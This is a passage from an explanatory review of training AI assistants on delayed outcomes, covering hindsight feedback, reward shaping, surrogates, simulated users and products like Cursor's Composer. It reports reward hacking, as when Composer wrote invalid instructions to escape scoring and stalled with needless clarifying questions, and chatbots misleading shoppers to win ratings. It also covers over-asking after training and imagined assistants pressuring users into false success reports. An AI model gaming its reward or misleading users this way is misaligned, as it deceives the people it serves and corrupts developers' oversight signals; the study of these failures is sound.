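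The table shows the results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. PPO and DPO are two standard training methods. PPO trains a reward model first, and DPO learns directly from the comparisons.

| Training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight feedback | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight feedback | 0.35 | 0.18 |

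Training on immediate feedback left customers very satisfied but badly served. Hindsight training lowered satisfaction but led to better purchases. It still worked when the small chatbot model also simulated the outcomes, with a utility of 0.12 under PPO.

The pattern was the same in two further tests, with a slightly newer model advising on restaurants and online courses. Immediate feedback raised satisfaction and lowered true utility, while hindsight feedback raised true utility.

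### Real shoppers and the two chatbots

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained on hindsight. Participants received a requirement, asked about features and prices, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep the item or return it, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

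| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received similar first ratings, so a company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

This is good evidence that immediate ratings can teach a model to mislead people and that simulated outcomes can prevent it, but it is weak evidence about planning. The models were small even when the study came out. Participants made one choice in about five minutes, to meet someone else's requirement, and didn't spend their own money. The chatbot helped almost entirely by describing a list of features truthfully.

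For an exercise plan, the simulator has to predict how a person will behave after reading the reply. A television's resolution stays the same whatever the customer does, but whether someone is still swimming in week six depends on their behaviour, which the conversation is supposed to influence. If the simulator overestimates how well people will follow enthusiastic plans, the assistant can earn higher rewards by writing them. Hiding the conversation from the world model stops the assistant's replies from distorting facts about products, but this can't work for a forecast of behaviour, which has to take the conversation into account. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, many-stage situations will need more elaborate simulations.

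### Cheaper and dearer signals

Anderson and colleagues describe three signals, in order of cost, that a company could use to train an assistant that gives advice about people's lives. Their example is someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous messages. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeating it for weeks can stop the person from facing the situation. A rater who sees one reply at a time would never penalise it.

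| Signal | In the exercise example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Markers in each reply | Does the reply let an undecided user stay undecided for now? | Evidence that the marker goes with better outcomes |
| A model that predicts the outcome | After ten replies, how likely is this user to be exercising in a month? | Many past conversations with known outcomes |
| Comparison of whole conversations | Which of two users regrets their plan less a month later? | Follow-up answers for every conversation compared |

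Good markers are hard to find, although they are easy to score. Motivational interviewing researchers have looked for them for decades, and even change talk is only weakly linked to what clients do later. An assistant trained to maximise change talk might become very good at getting users to talk about changing without helping them do it.

Comparing whole conversations avoids having to work out which reply mattered, but it requires far more conversations. Methods that credit individual replies often have other requirements, such as an extra trained model, labels for each step, or many simulated continuations of the same conversation, according to *TRACE* (2026).

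The user's next message can help too. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) points out that a final reward shows whether a conversation succeeded but not where it started to go well or badly, and uses the user's reactions as evidence of where that happened. When the exerciser answers a suggestion about lunchtime runs with "the office has no showers", the assistant gets feedback on that suggestion without waiting a month.

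### Adding rewards without changing the goal

An outcome predictor can supply a reward after every reply, but rewarding each reply with the predicted chance of success would teach the assistant to keep the user talking. Suppose the predictor gives a user who wants to exercise a 50% chance of success, and the assistant receives 0.5 points for each reply. Twenty replies would earn the assistant 10 points, while the user actually exercising would earn it only 1.

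*Potential-based shaping* avoids this by rewarding only changes in the prediction. If Φ is the prediction before a reply and Φ′ the prediction after it, the extra reward is

F = γΦ′ − Φ

Suppose γ is 1 and the prediction starts at 0.40. A question about free evenings raises it to 0.55, which adds 0.15 to the reward. A lecture about heart disease lowers it to 0.45, which subtracts 0.10. When the real outcome arrives, it replaces the prediction and Φ becomes 0. The extra rewards add up to −0.40, because every value in between cancels out. The assistant's total is therefore the real outcome minus 0.40, whatever it said along the way. Subtracting the same amount from the total for every possible conversation doesn't change which conversation is best.

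Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that extra rewards of this form don't change the best strategy. In theory, even a poor predictor does no lasting harm, though it may slow learning. But as Anderson and colleagues note, shaping helps only with assigning credit, so someone still has to decide which outcome to reward.

A real example is ADAPT, an exercise trial planned for autumn 2026 and described in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026). Twice a day from Monday to Saturday, a program will decide whether to send each participant an activity suggestion. The program aims to improve how people feel about being active, which a questionnaire measures once a week. Twelve decisions therefore share one outcome, and a participant who stays for all 36 weeks provides at most 432 decisions and 36 outcomes.

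Suggestions can also backfire slowly. A reminder may prompt a walk today, while too many reminders make people find the app less useful and stop opening it. One version of the program's weekly reward takes account of this by using the app's perceived usefulness as Φ:

reward = feeling about activity next week + γ × usefulness next week − usefulness this week

### Early results that stand in for late ones

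Shaping keeps its guarantee only if training eventually uses the real outcome. When most users never answer the follow-up, a company may be tempted to train on an earlier result instead, which economists call a *surrogate*. In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and colleagues examined a job-training programme in California and found that employment in the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

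Engineers who build recommender systems do something similar. Yuyan Wang and colleagues at Google looked for early patterns of use, such as consuming varied content, that predicted how often people would visit a platform in the long run. They then rewarded a recommender for producing those patterns. Visiting more often is a long-term outcome, but it is at least as much the company's goal as the user's.

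An early outcome is a reliable surrogate for a later one only if the assistant's help affects the later outcome entirely through the early one. Exercise sessions in the second week may fail this test as a surrogate for sessions in the third month. Suppose one assistant helps people find a sport they like and another makes them feel guilty about skipping. Both could lead to the same number of sessions in week two, but Sheldon and Elliot's research suggests that effort driven by pressure tends not to last. The two assistants would then get equal scores, even though the second one's users would probably exercise less by the third month.

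ADAPT uses step counts in the next four hours and people's daily expectations of how activity will feel as intermediate measures. Experts drew a diagram of how these should lead to the weekly result. The measures help the program learn which suggestions mattered, but keeping the weekly questionnaire as the target is safer than rewarding steps alone.

### Looking a few turns ahead

Some delayed outcomes arrive within the conversation, as when the answer to a question improves the plan three messages later. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, train a model to take this into account. For each possible reply, a simulated user continues the conversation several times, and the reply's reward is the average result:

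reward of a reply = average over simulated continuations of (task success − length penalty + interactivity)

The length penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write. Another AI model scores interactivity. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between results and computation.

Wu and colleagues compared three versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model: the original, the original with instructions to ask questions, and one trained with the look-ahead reward.

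| Simulated task | Original | Told to ask questions | Trained with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the target text (BLEU score) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding problems solved | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Hard maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

They also had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. People who used the trained assistant took 10.4% less time than those who used the original, and 56.9% gave their document a top score, compared with 39.3%. One participant liked that it made "you think of things you never thought of". Another complained that it asked for information they had already given.

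The training made the model ask for clarification more often, including when it didn't need to. In a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions, up from 16.3%, but it answered only 72.3% of clear questions directly, down from 90.4%. A user who has described their week in detail and wants a schedule would be more likely to get an unnecessary question first.

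CollabLLM shows that developers can reward an assistant's question based on what it leads to. But the outcome is still a finished text, produced minutes later, and each simulated task came with a target document or a correct answer. If researchers scored the exerciser's plan against an expert's schedule, they would again be judging a plan by how it looks on paper.

### Writing the predictable parts

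*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs no outcome data. It is designed to increase a person's *empowerment*, meaning how much their choices affect what happens next. The assistant, called Empower, should write the parts that anyone would have written the same way and stop where there is a real decision to make.

Ellis and colleagues applied this to programming. They took existing programs, cut each one off at a random point and asked a language model how predictable the rest was. The assistant learned to suggest the longest continuation that satisfied

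−log₂ P(continuation | program so far) < η

P is the probability the language model assigns to the whole continuation, and η is a threshold the developers choose. The assistant continues only while P stays above about 80% when η is 0.32, or about 6% when η is 4.

In tests with a simulated programmer, assistants trained this way raised the share of problems solved by an average of 192% compared with an assistant trained to suggest fixed lengths of code. Eighteen real programmers also tried an Empower assistant and an ordinary one, without knowing which was which, and fourteen preferred Empower. It made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, compared with 333), but people accepted a larger share of them (8.1%, compared with 6.2%) and later deleted less of the code they accepted.

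This resembles the split that suits the exerciser, where the assistant writes the routine parts and leaves the days and the fallback blank. But how predictable a line is doesn't show whether the user should be the one to decide it. "Monday, Wednesday and Friday" is probably the most predictable line in any three-day exercise plan, so an assistant trained on typical plans would fill it in. It might then leave blank how quickly to build up after a year off, where plans vary and the user most needs an expert. For personal plans, the method would need to estimate what varies between people's lives. Ellis and colleagues tested it only on competitive programming problems, and nobody has shown that it helps anyone carry out a plan.

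### Products that learn from what users do

Coding companies already train models on users' later actions, because the results arrive quickly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor updates its coding model, Composer. Cursor releases a version, turns users' reactions into rewards, uses them to adjust the model, tests it and releases it again. The cycle takes about five hours.

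In a randomised comparison, this training made edits 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code and dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less likely. The gains are small, but whether users keep the code measures help much better than whether they like the reply. Cursor used a similar method to train a model that completes code as people type. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

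Exercise apps also have good data on later behaviour. *NudgeRank* (2024) describes a system that sent personalised messages to 84,764 users of a health app for twelve weeks. These users took 6.17% more steps a day than users who received no messages, though the trial tested reminders rather than planning.

No company seems to have announced that it trains a general assistant on whether people carried out their personal plans. Composer's developers usually get a reaction within an hour, and they want reactions to the version they are currently training. The results of an exercise plan take weeks to appear, and the assistant receives them only if the user comes back or agrees to share data.

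### Simulated users who never give up

Simulated users could replace the missing data, but current ones seem to be poor at simulating what a planning assistant needs to predict. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, a language model wrote the customer's next message, and Chen compared it with the customer's actual message on a five-step scale from resisting (0) to deciding to buy (4).

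The simulated messages overstated customers' keenness by only 0.09 steps for those who eventually paid, but by 0.40 steps for those who didn't. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages, compared with 13.5% for simulated ones. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest barely reduced the difference in error between buyers and non-buyers, because it then made eventual buyers too reluctant.

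An assistant trained on these simulated users would rarely see someone put off exercising with "maybe next month" and leave the conversation. That resistance matters because sustain talk (arguments against changing) predicted later behaviour better than change talk (arguments for changing) did. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers considered the offer, compared with 45% of real ones, so training would also make pushy replies look more effective than they are.

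The problem extends beyond sales. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and gave more positive feedback than the people did.

Simulated users also differ from one another. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, found that real users pushed back against 20.5% of replies that challenged their view and 8.2% of replies that endorsed it. A simulator based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna pushed back against 27.1% of both kinds of reply. It objected mostly when the assistant was wrong, even when the assistant endorsed the view the simulator was supposed to hold. Simulators based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 reacted to being challenged much as people do, but objected far too often overall. Developers therefore have to check each simulator. For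 planning, they could run a real trial first, have the simulator predict who would still be exercising, and use it for training only if its predictions were accurate for the people who stopped.

### Earning the reward without helping

Training also exposes weaknesses in a reward that its designers never noticed. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer, a model that reads files and runs commands by writing instructions in a set format. In the first, the developers initially discarded examples with invalid instructions. Composer then started writing invalid instructions on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example couldn't lower its score.

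Follow-up surveys have the same weakness. If developers train only on users who answer, an assistant can improve its score by driving away users who are likely to fail before they reply. Cursor fixed its problem by counting invalid instructions as failures. Counting every silent user as a failure is harsher, since many people who are happily swimming also ignore surveys, but it removes the incentive to drive users away.

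In the second case, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The share of replies with edits fell sharply until the developers changed the reward. A planning assistant penalised for failed plans could likewise learn to keep asking questions without ever helping the user reach a plan. An observer could mistake this for scaffolding. The remedy is to base the reward on outcomes for everyone who asked for help, including those who left without a plan.

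Easy goals are a bigger danger in training than in a trial with a fixed target, because the assistant can influence the target during the conversation. It might suggest "perhaps start with once a week", which is sometimes excellent advice but can also be a way to earn the reward by lowering the target.

If the assistant that helps with a plan also asks about progress, it can press users to report success. Suppose half of users follow through, and 10% of the others falsely claim that they did. The reported rate is then 55%. If a cheerful "You managed your swims, didn't you?" raises false claims to 30%, the reported rate becomes 65%. That ten-point increase is twice as large as a real five-point improvement in follow-through. A separate system should therefore ask the question in fixed wording, and recorded activity should count for more than self-reports wherever it exists.

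### Whose idea of a good outcome?

In Liang and colleagues' formula, the rewards depend on the user's own preferences. The shopping experiments supplied these as a fixed requirement, but people's aims are less settled. On Sunday the exerciser may want three sessions a week, but on Thursday want an evening with the children. In three months they may be glad they kept going, or wish they had spent the time differently. Training on later outcomes gives more weight to the user's later judgment, which isn't available during the conversation.

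A user who asks for help with a friendship may be satisfied with an outcome that hurt the friend. Training an assistant only on the user's results leaves out that harm, so Anderson and colleagues want developers to add limits on harm to others. Companies that earn more when people keep using an assistant may also prefer a long-term measure such as continued use, although someone whose exercise routine is going well may no longer need the assistant. Anderson and colleagues therefore want companies to publish what each mode aims for, so that users and auditors can compare its behaviour with that aim.

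Empower leaves the decisions to the person, so it doesn't have to define a good outcome. But leaving decisions to people is also a judgment about what is good for them, and it suits someone who wants to choose more than someone who wants the job done.

The fairest training target is probably the goal the user states before the assistant says anything, as long as the user can change it later. But letting users change the goal also lets the assistant talk them into an easier one, which would raise its score. Someone who drops from three exercise sessions to one may have needed the rest, or the assistant may have persuaded them. The training data will look the same in both cases unless someone asks the user why they changed the goal.
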